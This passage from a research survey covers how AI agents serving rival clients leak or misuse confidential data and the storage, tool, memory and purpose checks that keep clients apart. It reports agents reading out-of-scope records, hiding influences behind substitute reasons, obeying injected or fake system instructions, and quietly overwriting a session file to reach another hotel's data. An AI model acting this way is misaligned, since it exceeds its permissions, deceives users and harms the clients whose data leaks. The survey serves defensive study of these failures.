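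The averages depend heavily on the conditions the researchers chose. They told some agents to act ethically and others to be ruthless, and in some runs they put the firm's survival at stake. The models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 generations, are also much weaker than those a contractor would probably use now.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to a common reading of the 2023 experiment, that GPT-4 intended to deceive. The prompt gave the model a role, an objective and pressure to perform, and changing the instructions substantially changed how often it traded. The model may have continued the story it was given without any deceptive aim. Shkolnikov compares this with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. That system would trade and deny it a quarter of the time without any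 intent to deceive.

This is a good objection to claims about motives, but a weaker answer to B, which loses its employee whether the agent schemed or was only playing a role. The objection also suggests that contractors should avoid telling their agents to win no matter what, because that instruction may create the same pressure that produced the bad behaviour in the simulation.

### Reasons that leave out the real influence

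Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To measure how much this reasoning leaves out, researchers have added hints to exam questions. If a hint changes a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

The best-known study, from 2025, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. The rate also varied by kind of hint, averaging only 54% for hints that invited the models to flatter the user's opinion.

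The higher figures may mean that some newer models report their reasoning more fully, although the two studies tested different models. Even the best model in Young's study failed to mention about one influential hint in ten. The models had no general instruction to keep the hints secret, whereas an agent told never to mention B has an additional reason to leave it out of its reasoning. The agents in Taraz and colleagues' experiment often gave substitute reasons under such instructions.

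The influence may also be present before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint. They were as accurate as a second language model that read the full reasoning afterwards. Reading the reasoning may therefore add little to what the model's internal state already reveals, although the experiment does not prove that the written reasoning was irrelevant to the answer.

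An agent's written reasoning can therefore show that it misused data but cannot prove that it did not. For some commercial models, the contractor cannot see the raw reasoning at all.

### Whose data, and which models

None of these experiments focused on a single agent holding the files of two competing clients. The table lists whose information was at risk in each agent study and the most recent models tested.

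| Study | Most recent models | Whose information was at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | People in the records the agent could search |
| Cheong and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The user, and the user's contacts and family |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi K2 | The user's company and colleagues |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | People mentioned in the user's applications |
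| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A customer |
| Taraz and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | The employee the agent represented |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna | The user |
| Onyame and colleagues | Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 | Companies planning a merger |

By December 2026, newer versions had replaced all the Claude, GPT and Kimi models in the table, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The newer versions might be more careful, but Claude Opus 5's 32.5% in one study is not evidence of improvement over Claude Sonnet 4's 52% in another, because the studies use different tasks and count different things.

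It is also unclear whether agents would behave better or worse with rival clients' data. An agent might recognise a competitor's payroll as obviously off limits. But a competitor's payroll is far more useful for setting a job offer than a stranger's home address is for reading a laboratory result, so the agent has more reason to use it.

### Possible explanations

One likely cause is that developers train agents to complete tasks. Opening an extra file may help an agent succeed, and training that rewards only success does not discourage it. This would explain why the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study that completed more tasks tended to read more out-of-scope data, and why agents searched unauthorised records when a form field was missing. It also fits Cheong and colleagues' results. When they explicitly restricted which sources agents could use, success fell to 30%, and agents still disclosed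 unauthorised data in 77% of the tasks they completed.

But agents can show restraint and still complete their tasks. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra completed about as many tasks as competing models that read or leaked much more. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the difference to deliberate privacy training, since the commercial models in their study were more likely than the open-weight ones to withhold out-of-scope data they had read. That is plausible, but their experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot establish the cause.

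A second explanation is that models have learned which types of data people consider sensitive, and give less weight to where the data came from or what it was for. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents leaked credit-card information in 17% of cases but personal preferences in 85%. Shahriar and colleagues' agents almost never revealed which bank or health provider the user had, but often revealed the user's occupation or subscription plan. Under the strong confidentiality instruction, Taraz and colleagues' agents almost always kept private their employee's wish to avoid a colleague, but 16% of them disclosed from the same private conversation that the employee was unprepared for one of the tasks.

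If this explanation is right, an agent might hesitate to use the engineer's salary but freely use B's pay grades or the month in which B pays retention bonuses. Neither is an obviously secret kind of information, but both are confidential because B supplied them for another purpose.

A third possibility is that models learn mainly from conversations with one user at a time. Nearly everything in the context window is then there to help with that user's request, so using all of it is usually right. This is not true for an agent with many clients, which can have B's payroll in its context window while handling a request from A. The Claude Sonnet 5 agent that used a private fact "internally" is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies tests it. A direct test would compare how often a salary figure changes an agent's advice to A when the figure is labelled as A's data and when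 the same figure is labelled as B's.

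## Keeping clients apart in storage, memory and model weights

An agent cannot act on a salary figure it never receives. Long before language models existed, firms that advise competing companies made rules limiting which client information their staff could receive. They called this a Chinese wall, though many now say "ethical wall" or "information barrier". *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned it into a mathematical model that a computer could enforce.

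### The Chinese wall

In the model, every file concerns one company, a company's files make up its dataset, and companies that compete with each other form a conflict-of-interest class. At the payroll bureau, A and B belong to one class and hospital C to another. The read rule lets a user open a file only if it meets one of these conditions:

- It belongs to a company whose files the user has already opened.
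- It belongs to a conflict class in which the user has opened nothing.

An agent that has opened A's payroll may therefore open hospital C's payroll but not B's. If it had opened B's first, it could not open A's. The computer has to record what each user has opened, because it may have to grant one user's request and refuse the same request from another.

The write rule prevents indirect leaks between clients. Suppose one agent works for A and C, and another for B and C. Both obey the read rule, but if the first copies A's pay bands into C's file, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's file only if the read rule allows access and the user cannot read undisguised information from any other company. Disguised information may circulate freely. They assume that a firm with enough data can hide which company each item came from. Data from two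 clients is not enough, since A could use its own figure of 55,000 and an average of 58,000 to work out that B's is 61,000.

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that a user who has read two companies' files can then write nothing, even if the companies don't compete. Sandhu proposed separating the person from the programs they run. A consultant may work for a bank and an oil company, but each running program may read and write only one company's files. The consultant still remembers what they read in both companies' files, and Sandhu accepted this because no computer system can stop a consultant from leaking a secret by telephone.

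Brewer and Nash warned against treating each program as a new user, because a consultant could then open one rival's file in one program and the other rival's file in another. With a language model, this risk depends on what carries over between sessions. If the bureau wipes the context window after B's payroll run and nothing else carries over, the model starts the next job without B's data and can reasonably count as a new user. But notes, saved sessions and weights trained on B's jobs do carry over, so the bureau has to record which clients' data went into each of them and keep any that contain B's data out of A's jobs.

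The Chinese wall is also looser than purpose limitation. It lets a new agent that has opened no files start with B's, even to answer a question from A. It also lets an agent working on A's job read C's payroll, although C supplied it only to have its staff paid. The bureau needs a stricter rule that limits each job to one client's data, whether or not the clients compete.

*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives each department its own running copy of a model and deletes the conversation after use. In 72 trials of realistic failures, deletion worked 76.75% of the time on average. In another 55 trials, the separation between departments stopped 92% of attacks. Misconfigured credentials and shared logging systems remained weak points.

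### Who chooses the client in a tool call

Agents usually reach stored data through tools. A payroll tool might take a client and a month as arguments and check that the caller has permission to see that client's data. This check works for an ordinary program, whose code determines which client it asks for. When an agent calls the tool, the model writes the client argument, and anything in the context window can affect what it writes, including prompt injections, which are instructions someone has planted in material the agent reads.

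Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, tested three setups in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agents did office work for one hotel using a login that covered three. In the first setup, the tools let the agent name the hotel and checked the name against the login. In the second, the tools had no hotel argument and took the hotel from the session. The third was the first plus an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

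Some trials included an ordinary-sounding request to compare the hotel's figures with another hotel's. With the first version of the tools, agents asked for the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 such trials, and the tool supplied it every time. The permission check worked as designed, because the login covered that hotel. Claude Opus 5 asked for the data in all 18 of its trials, while three GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15 of theirs. With the added instruction, there were no leaks in 33 trials, but that is few enough that the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

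Results were equally uneven for blatant attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 mini, followed a fake system directive in all 18 trials but never followed an instruction hidden in a guest's record. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the fake directive every time and the hidden instruction half the time. A contractor that relies on the model to refuse such instructions could therefore lose that protection by changing models.

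With the second version, no agent obtained another hotel's data by naming that hotel to the tool. But in 12 of 56 comparison trials, the agent got the data another way. These agents could run commands on the computer, and the test recorded the current hotel in an ordinary file. Seven agents overwrote the file and five created a new one, all without telling the user. Eleven of the twelve ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

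The remedy is to put the client's identity in a digitally signed login credential that the agent can't forge. The hotel company's real server does this, and it refused every altered or unsigned credential that Baig and colleagues tried. But the server limits an agent to the clients its credential covers, which may be more clients than the current job needs. If the bureau gives its agent a staff login for A, B and C, the agent can still open B's file while working on A's job. To prevent this, the bureau would have to issue a credential for that job that covers only A.

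The database also has to apply the restriction to every table a query touches. In the hotel database, about two fifths of the links between tables connected one hotel's data to another's at least once. The worst link did this in nearly 16% of rows, because a shared guest register connected bookings at one hotel to guest details entered by another. A payroll database could have the same fault. If the engineer once worked for A, a query about A's former staff might follow a shared employee record to the engineer's current salary at B.

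### Searching a shared document store

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often searches of a shared store leak one client's documents to another, with and without a permission check, which they call a gate. They created three fictional clients with 100 documents each, on partly overlapping topics, and ran 300 searches in which a user from one client asked for another client's documents.

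The gate reduced the share of these searches that returned at least one passage the user had no right to see from 98–100% to zero. It also stopped all 90 prompt-injection attempts, 62–80% of which succeeded without it. It added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer.

The searches behind the ungated figure were designed to find other clients' documents, so the figure does not show how often ordinary questions leak. In a separate test that made different clients' documents look very similar to the search software, 52% of ungated queries leaked. The zero is more informative because it follows from the design, provided that the login identifies the right client and every document carries the right owner's label. A sub-agent that reads B's payroll and saves "going rate about 61,000" in A's folder would defeat the gate, because B's information would then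 carry A's label.

Filtering the results after the search is secure but can miss nearly all the relevant passages. The software fetches the closest matches from all clients' documents, then discards those the user may not see. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, this method found every relevant passage in a store of 100 passages, 10% in a store of 1,000, and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. The share fell because other clients' documents made up nearly all the matches fetched. A database that applies the client filter during the search avoids this problem.

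Missing documents can also cause privacy problems. In Cheong and colleagues' study, form-filling agents often turned to sensitive records when the approved source lacked information they needed. If a poor filter hides client A's pay bands from an agent working for A, the agent may be more likely to look for client B's.

### Notes that outlast the job

Agents' notes need the same checks as clients' documents, and a memory service may offer several ways to retrieve a note. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them had built. They set up four groups of six agents inside one client's account. One agent in each group stored two secrets, and every agent then searched for all eight secrets.

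The service should have refused 164 of these searches, but it returned the secret in 72 of them (44%). It also failed to find 4 of the 28 secrets that agents were entitled to see. When an agent fetched a note directly by its identifier, the service identified the agent but checked only that it belonged to the right client. After the company fixed this, the service blocked all 36 forbidden fetches in a new test.

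Neither fault exposed one client's notes to another, and the study did not measure leaks between clients. The study still matters to the bureau because the bureau might buy a single account from a memory service and set up A, B and C as groups within it. Only the boundary that failed would then separate the bureau's clients. The 44% rate might not apply to other workloads, since a different test of the same service found no leaks between groups in 80 searches.

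Margalit and colleagues had more success tracing where notes came from. They created 50 chains of four notes, with each note recording which one it derived from, and recovered every chain with the correct authors. A bureau with such records could find every note derived from B's payroll and keep it out of A's jobs. But the test software, rather than an agent, filled in the links. An agent that writes "engineers at this grade move for about 62,000" would have to record that the figure came from B, and the experiment did not test whether agents do that reliably.

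### Saved sessions and shared caches

A contractor that runs a model on its own machines also has to separate clients inside the serving software, which passes requests to the model and manages its memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open-weight models. Two clients had different, valid access keys. One saved a conversation containing a secret, and the other tried to load that conversation.

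The second client succeeded in all 200 trials because the software checked that the key was valid but not that the saved conversation belonged to the key's holder. When the second client asked the model to continue the conversation, the model repeated the secret in 126 trials. Gemma and Qwen models did so every time, and a Phi-4 model once in 50. Even when the Phi-4 model did not repeat the secret, the secret had already reached the wrong session and could influence the model's answers. The flaw affects only servers with session saving switched on, and the researchers reported it to the software's maintainers.

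A prompt cache that works correctly can still leak information through response times. When the server had recently processed the same opening text, a Qwen model began to answer in about 47 milliseconds instead of 1,150, and the difference was just as clear over a real internet connection. Someone who can send prompts directly to the server could therefore guess a line from B's payroll and learn from the delay whether the guess was right. This would be difficult for A if the bureau's agent writes the prompts, because the whole opening has to match. A separate cache for each client removes the risk, and the bureau can still share cached standard instructions that contain no client data.

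Old prompts also remained in the server's working memory. After twelve clients had used the server in turn, Ibrahim and colleagues recovered text from the prompts of eleven. Clearing the places where they knew prompts were stored removed about 69% of the recovered text, but some text from each of the eleven clients remained. Reading it required another program on the same machine, so A could not do it by asking the agent a question, though an agent that can run commands on that machine might be able to. In a related test, the researchers found no prompts in the memory they examined once the server program had stopped, so restarting the program between clients may be safer than trying to clear its memory. Protecting that memory from the machine's operator requires special hardware.

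### Training on many clients' jobs

None of these controls applies to what a model has already learned. Fine-tuning is further training that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the example text more likely. A model fine-tuned on B's past payroll jobs may memorise particular salaries or learn more generally that engineers like this one cost about 62,000. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their gate controls what enters the context window but not what the weights contain.

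The simplest solution is a separate model for each client, but this means storing and running a full copy for everyone. Adapters are cheaper. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the contractor trains while leaving the base model unchanged. In the common method called LoRA, the adapted weights are

```
W′ = W + U · V
```

where W is a large table of weights in the base model, and U and V are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. U could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and V 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which is 65,536 numbers altogether, or 0.4% as many. The bureau would load A's adapter for A's jobs and B's for B's, and never train the shared base on client data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite a system that serves thousands of adapters on modest hardware, so storage need not be the obstacle. A small client may simply have too few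 past jobs to teach its adapter much.

"Permissioned" language models, which Jayaraman and colleagues proposed in 2025, link adapters to users' access rights. The software can activate an adapter trained on one dataset, merge several adapters, or use one trained on several datasets, provided the user may see all the data involved. This suits a company whose staff have different access rights. For the bureau, activating a single client's adapter would keep rivals' data apart, but merging A's and B's adapters would pool their data again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also object that the method lacks structural separation between organisations, because they may still share everything in the system except the adapters.

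FlexOlmo, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, allows more sharing. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several parallel blocks of weights and a router that selects which blocks process each piece of text. Each data owner trains its own block alongside a fixed public one, without giving its data to anyone. The developers then combine the blocks and can later leave any of them out without retraining. Adding the owners' blocks raised the public model's scores by an average of 41% across 31 tests. The largest version had 37 billion weights.

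The bureau could in principle answer A's queries using the public expert, A's own expert and those of clients that had agreed to share, leaving out B's. But FlexOlmo's experts learned from large collections of material such as news, code and academic papers, so its results don't show that an expert trained on one firm's payroll would be useful.

### Limiting or deleting what the model learned

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It lets everyone's data into one model but limits how much any one contribution can change the result. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one contribution, a training method M is differentially private when

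```
P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ
```

for every set S of possible resulting models. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε at 2, an outcome with a 1% chance without the contribution has at most about a 7.4% chance with it. The usual training method limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise.

Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality considerably. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model trained this way with ε at 2, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. A contractor that uses differential privacy only to fine-tune an existing model may lose less quality, since the base model keeps its general abilities.

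VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens, whereas B's payroll runs to thousands of lines. If one client supplies k passages, ε for the client as a whole can be k times as large, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful. The bureau would have to count all of B's data as a single contribution. Suppose training averages the updates from n clients and caps each update at size L. One client can then move the average by about L/n, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that movement. That movement is only L/3,000 with 3,000 clients, but it is L/3 with just A, B and C, and noise large enough to hide it would let the model learn very little.

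For a contractor with thousands of clients, though, differential privacy roughly matches the distinction that the law on service improvement seems to draw between general lessons and one client's facts.

Deletion after training, or machine unlearning, is useful mainly when a client leaves. Retraining without that client's data is certain to work. A contractor can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of the models. Other methods need less computation and adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. Researchers reported in 2024 that several such methods left about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in place. When they rounded the weights to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose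 to 83%, apparently because the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

Even perfect deletion could not keep A and B apart while both are clients, because B's own jobs would lose B's data too.

| Method | Effect on B's knowledge during A's job | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | Absent, if the base model never learned from clients | Each adapter learns from one client only |
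| Removable experts | Absent when B's expert is left out | A larger model; unproven for small clients |
| Differential privacy | Present, but with a limit on B's effect | Lower quality, especially with few clients |
| Deletion after training | Present until deletion, and perhaps afterwards | Retraining, or uncertain removal |

### The price of separation

Keeping clients apart can take less computing time than it seems. In the hotel database, a query with all the safeguards took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 for a simple filter by hotel. But about nine tenths of the extra time came from checking for deleted records without a suitable index, which has little to do with keeping hotels apart. Having enough agents is not much of a problem either. Brewer and Nash's rules require at least as many users as companies in the largest conflict class, so a consultancy with forty competing clients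 needs forty analysts. A bureau can start forty separate agent sessions far more cheaply.

Lost learning is a more serious drawback. If the agent discovers during B's payroll run that a new tax rule breaks a standard calculation, strict separation stops it from using that lesson for A. The bureau can have a person review the lesson and copy it into shared instructions without B's figures. This works for a tax rule, which is public anyway, but works badly for the subtler skills a model picks up from thousands of jobs, which nobody can write down and check.

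Separation also can't help with a job that needs more than one client's data. The agreed salary survey needs the payrolls of A, B and C. Under the Chinese wall, no ordinary user could read both A's and B's payrolls, so the bureau would need a special process with permission to read all three and release only averages. The wall would keep other agents out of that process but would not control what the process did with the data.

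Some transfers of data between rivals are required. Suppose the firms are in Britain and the engineer accepts A's offer halfway through the tax year. The engineer's P45, the leaving form from B, normally goes to A and shows the pay and tax so far that year, so that A can deduct the right tax. B's salary information is then properly in A's own file. If A later asks the agent how large a pay rise to offer, keeping the clients' files separate will not stop the agent from using that information.

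## Checking purpose at each step of a task

To make sure A's agent uses the P45 only for tax, software needs a record of what each item of data may be used for and has to compare this with what the agent is doing at that moment.

### Purposes in a database

Byun and Li (2008), in *Purpose based access control for privacy protection in relational database systems*, showed how a database can check the purpose of each query. Each item of data carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Every query declares a purpose, and the database returns only the items whose lists permit it.

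The purposes form a tree, with general purposes above specific ones. Allowing a purpose allows everything beneath it. Prohibiting a purpose blocks everything beneath it and everything above it, and a prohibition always overrides a permission:

```
permitted = below(allowed) − [ below(prohibited) ∪ above(prohibited) ]
```

Here "below" and "above" both include the listed purposes themselves. Suppose B allows "any work for B" but prohibits "pay surveys", which is below it in the tree. A query for running B's payroll succeeds, but one for a pay survey fails. A query that declares only "any work for B" also fails, because that could include a pay survey. This is useful when agents' jobs tend to be vaguely worded.

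To apply this to the engineer's record, the bureau could give each purpose a code with a single 1 in it: 0100 for running B's payroll and 0010 for pricing A's job offers. B's salary entries have 0100 as their allowed code and 0000 as their prohibited code. While working for A, the agent sends this query, in which the last line is Byun and Li's addition to SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

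```
SELECT salary FROM payroll
WHERE employee = 'E-417'
FOR Pricing-A-offers
```

The software rewrites the query before running it:

```
SELECT salary FROM payroll
WHERE employee = 'E-417'
  AND Comp_Check('0010', salary_aip, salary_pip)
  AND Comp_Check('0010', employee_aip, employee_pip)
```

The suffixes `aip` and `pip` mark the allowed and prohibited codes. `Comp_Check` fails if the declared code shares a 1 with the prohibited code, or shares none with the allowed code. Since 0010 and 0100 have no 1 in common, the database leaves out the row and the agent receives nothing. With B's payroll as the declared purpose, the same query would return 61,000.

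The rewritten query also checks the employee column, which the agent did not ask to see. Byun and Li check every column that a query mentions because the query's conditions can reveal data too. For example, a search for the names of B's engineers who earn more than 60,000 returns only names, but anyone who knows the search conditions learns that each engineer listed earns more than that.

The bureau can label a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry. Labelling every entry is the most precise option but takes the most storage and query time. In Byun and Li's tests, it doubled the size of a table with very short rows and slowed queries a lot, but made little difference when the rows were long. The purposes also have to name the client. If B's entries allowed "payroll" in general, the agent could read them during A's pay run.

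### Labels that travel with the data

Byun and Li deliberately left aside what happens after a query returns. Nothing in their design stops a program from copying 61,000 into a file that has no purposes attached. Information-flow labels fill this gap. Such a label is a tag that travels with data and records whose it is and what it may be used for. When software makes new data out of old, the result inherits the restrictions of every source, so its permitted purposes are those that all the sources share:

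```
P(result) = P(source 1) ∩ P(source 2) ∩ …
```

Suppose client A's payroll data may be used only for A's pay run and an agreed survey, and client B's data only for B's pay run and the same survey. A file that combines the two may then be used only for the survey. If neither client had agreed to the survey, nobody could use the combined file for anything.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, runs the largest published system of this kind. Its earlier approach checked permissions one dataset at a time, which left engineers with too many datasets to audit individually (Meta, 2024). Meta replaced it with a labelling system called Policy Zones. Meta (2025) gives the most detailed description.

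In Meta's example, records of when messages were delivered carry the label `MESSAGING_DATA`. An engineer writes a query that counts each user's messages per day and saves the counts in a new table. Before the query runs, a parser works out which tables it reads and writes. A policy service then checks that the data may be used for the engineer's purpose and that the new table carries the same label. If either check fails, the query doesn't run. Otherwise, the service issues a signed token, which the storage system checks when the query opens the data.

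The labels extend to machine learning. A training run that reads labelled data takes on the label and passes it to the model it produces. A payroll bureau could use this to record that a model was trained on B's payrolls, which nobody could tell from the model's weights.

Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and checks tens of millions of data flows a day. This shows that a company can check purpose on this scale without putting each purpose's data in a separate store. The figures don't measure how often the system misses a forbidden use.

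The main difficulty is "label creep". If a program reads labelled data even incidentally, everything it derives becomes restricted. Waye (2025), one of the system's engineers, lists this among its design challenges in the talk *Policy Zones*. Meta lets engineers remove a label under rules specific to that label, for instance after a differentially private calculation or a review by a human expert. It also dropped an earlier, more expressive rule language because engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked something.

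Another difficulty is that the parser can tell which inputs feed which outputs in an SQL query, but may not be able to in a general-purpose program. Where Meta can't trace the connection, it still falls back on keeping data and processing separate.

In October 2025, Meta (2025) described extending its privacy infrastructure to generative AI products, with its AI glasses as the main example. InfoQ (2026) reports that the infrastructure's controls evaluate data flows as they happen and can log or block them, or send the data by an approved route.

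### What changes with an agent

Unlike an SQL query, whose inputs and outputs are fixed before it runs, an agent chooses what to read next as it works. The language model that drives it is an extreme case of the code that Meta's parser can't trace, because any input can affect any output.

In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that permission at one point in a task does not carry over to the next. The payroll agent may read A's pay bands to answer A's question, but it needs separate permission to send them to an outside benchmarking service, because that discloses A's data to another company. Permissions can also go out of date during a task. A sub-agent that started work on B's payroll may return its results after the lead agent has moved on to A, and a cached copy of a file may remain available after the right to read the original has ended.

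### A permit for each request

A contractor may have good reason to give its agent broad access, since the agent does many jobs. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, from June 2026, narrows that access for each request by means of the short-lived permit mentioned earlier. If A asks what to offer the engineer, the process would go like this:

1. The software takes A's message as the only source of authority. Retrieved documents, tool results and the agent's own notes can inform the agent's plan but cannot add to the permit.
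2. A set of rules or a language model turns the message into a permit. This one might allow reading and summarising, cover only A's pay bands and the candidate's application, forbid exports, and expire once the agent has answered.
3. The software shows the agent only the tools that fit both the permit and the agent's standing permissions. The permit can remove access but never add any.
4. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software checks the tool, the records it names and the likely effect. A request for B's payroll falls outside the permit, so the software refuses it or asks A to clarify.
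5. A call that passes may go ahead at once, or the software may hold it as a draft for a person to approve. Risky actions and uncertain readings of the request never go ahead at once.

The check on a call's contents is needed because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent tries to create one of 2,350. The agent chose the right tool, but the permit limits the amount.

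The tests used three open-weight models and invented tasks. In 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action went through, though the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 108 trials of ordinary tasks, the agents completed none outright and produced an acceptable draft in 36. Because the system completed so little, the lack of unsafe actions is weak evidence. The underlying software also accounts for part of this result. It turns risky changes into drafts, so it let no unsafe action through even in a scripted test without permits.

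In 67 of the 72 ordinary trials without an acceptable draft, the agent had written a malformed tool call, so stronger models would probably do better. Writing the permits was harder. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action a user wanted in 73–85% of cases but the exact records in only 18–58%. A permit that includes "look up pay" but leaves out "A's records only" doesn't protect B. In a reanalysis under stricter rules for permits, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the number of acceptable drafts fell from 36 to 15.

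The check itself is fast. In the scripted test, a typical request took about a quarter of a millisecond. When real models wrote the permits and plans, the slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

A simpler alternative is to fix the permissions for each tool in advance. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) does this for tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Each server gets a list of the files, networks and other resources it may reach, and the software blocks everything else, adding an average of 0.6 milliseconds. The list doesn't change with the current request, so a payroll server that may open every client's files can open client B's at any time.

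### Filtering documents before the agent reads them

Privacy Conductor, the document filter that Thornton and colleagues published in October 2026, puts a gate between the agent and the document store. A search first returns only the identifiers of matching documents. The gate then checks which of them the person asking may see, and the software fetches text for the agent only after this check.

The gate decides what to release based on the requester's role, the people or files assigned to that requester, and each document's label. It doesn't take the wording of the request into account, so rewording a request can't make it release more. It also doesn't check the purpose. If the bureau gives its agent the role of payroll contractor and assigns it to B, the gate will release B's payroll regardless of how the agent will use it. The bureau could get closer to a purpose check by creating separate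 roles for "B's payroll contractor" and "A's adviser", because the gate treats one person acting in two roles as two requesters.

Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on all 2,520 possible pairings of 105 invented clinic documents and 24 requesters. Every decision matched the written policy. This shows that the software follows its policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy is any good or whether an agent can do its work under it.

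The more informative test replaced the human-written labels with labels from language models. Depending on the model, the gate then released documents in 9 to 64 cases where the policy prohibited it, and withheld them in 26 to 100 cases where the policy allowed release. The models judged sensitivity correctly for 78–86% of documents, but chose the right list of permitted roles for only 23–80%. When they labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed between runs.

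Thornton and colleagues convincingly explain that somebody has to decide who should see a document, because its contents don't show this. B's payroll file, for example, does not record what B and the bureau agreed. A person who knows the contract has to write the label specifying who should see the file, and a model can at most suggest a draft.

### Planning ahead and judging the whole sequence

PrivacyFlow, also from October 2026, relies much more on the model's judgement. Staab and colleagues have one copy of a model plan the task before another carries it out. For each piece of data, the planner notes who created it, in what setting and for what purpose, then considers what each recipient already knows and could work out. This step should catch the two-firm benchmark that reveals B's pay. The planner then approves the plan, blocks it, revises it to share less, or asks the user.

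In tests on 986 sequences of office tasks with six models, PrivacyFlow cut the number of steps with a leak by 53–80%. The share of sequences with no leak rose from 13–53% to 59–82%. A plain instruction to protect privacy did far less, changing the share of leak-free steps by no more than about three percentage points in either direction.

The drop in task performance varied by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average task score fell from 0.97 to 0.94, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Staab and colleagues report the added time and token use only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose sequences took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 called for consulting the user at 89% of steps, so a payroll clerk would have to make many of the agent's decisions. The software also doesn't force the second model to keep to the approved plan.

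Rules about sequences of actions catch a different problem. Running B's payroll is allowed, and so is advising A, but an agent should not do one straight after the other with B's figures still in its context window. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express such rules as functions:

```
π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1
```

In this formula, A stands for the agent, not for client A. P is the list of steps taken so far, s is the next step the agent proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the contractor's agents. The result is the probability that step s would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action.

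One of their rules is an information barrier like the Chinese wall. The function returns 1 if the shared record shows that the agent has opened data on one side and the next step involves the other. The record has to be shared because a sub-agent may have done the reading. Another rule becomes stricter as the agent handles more sensitive data. If B's payroll rates 3 on a scale that goes up to 4, every later message to an outsider scores 0.75, whatever the message contains. The software combines several rules into the probability that the step breaks at least one:

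```
v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…
```

Scores of 0.75 and 0.2 combine to 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8. The formula assumes the rules are independent, but often they won't be, because the same sensitive file may trigger several of them. Kaptein and colleagues present a framework without experiments and list the calibration of these scores as an open problem. An information barrier avoids that problem because it returns only 0 or 1.

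| Check | Measured protection | Effect on the work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit for each request | No unsafe actions in 198 trials, but 40 unsafe drafts | 0 of 108 ordinary tasks completed outright | Slowest 5% of runs took at least 10–50 seconds |
| Document filter | All 2,520 decisions correct with human labels; 9–64 wrong releases with model labels | Not measured | Not measured |
| Planning each data flow | 53–80% fewer steps with a leak | Average task score down by 3–19 points out of 100 | 3.9 times as long, for one model |
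| Rules on sequences | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each experiment used different tasks and counted different failures. Fixed checks outside the model seem the better foundation for the bureau, because their errors come from labels and permits that a person can inspect and correct. A planner like PrivacyFlow could then help with cases that no rule covers.

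### Who declares the purpose

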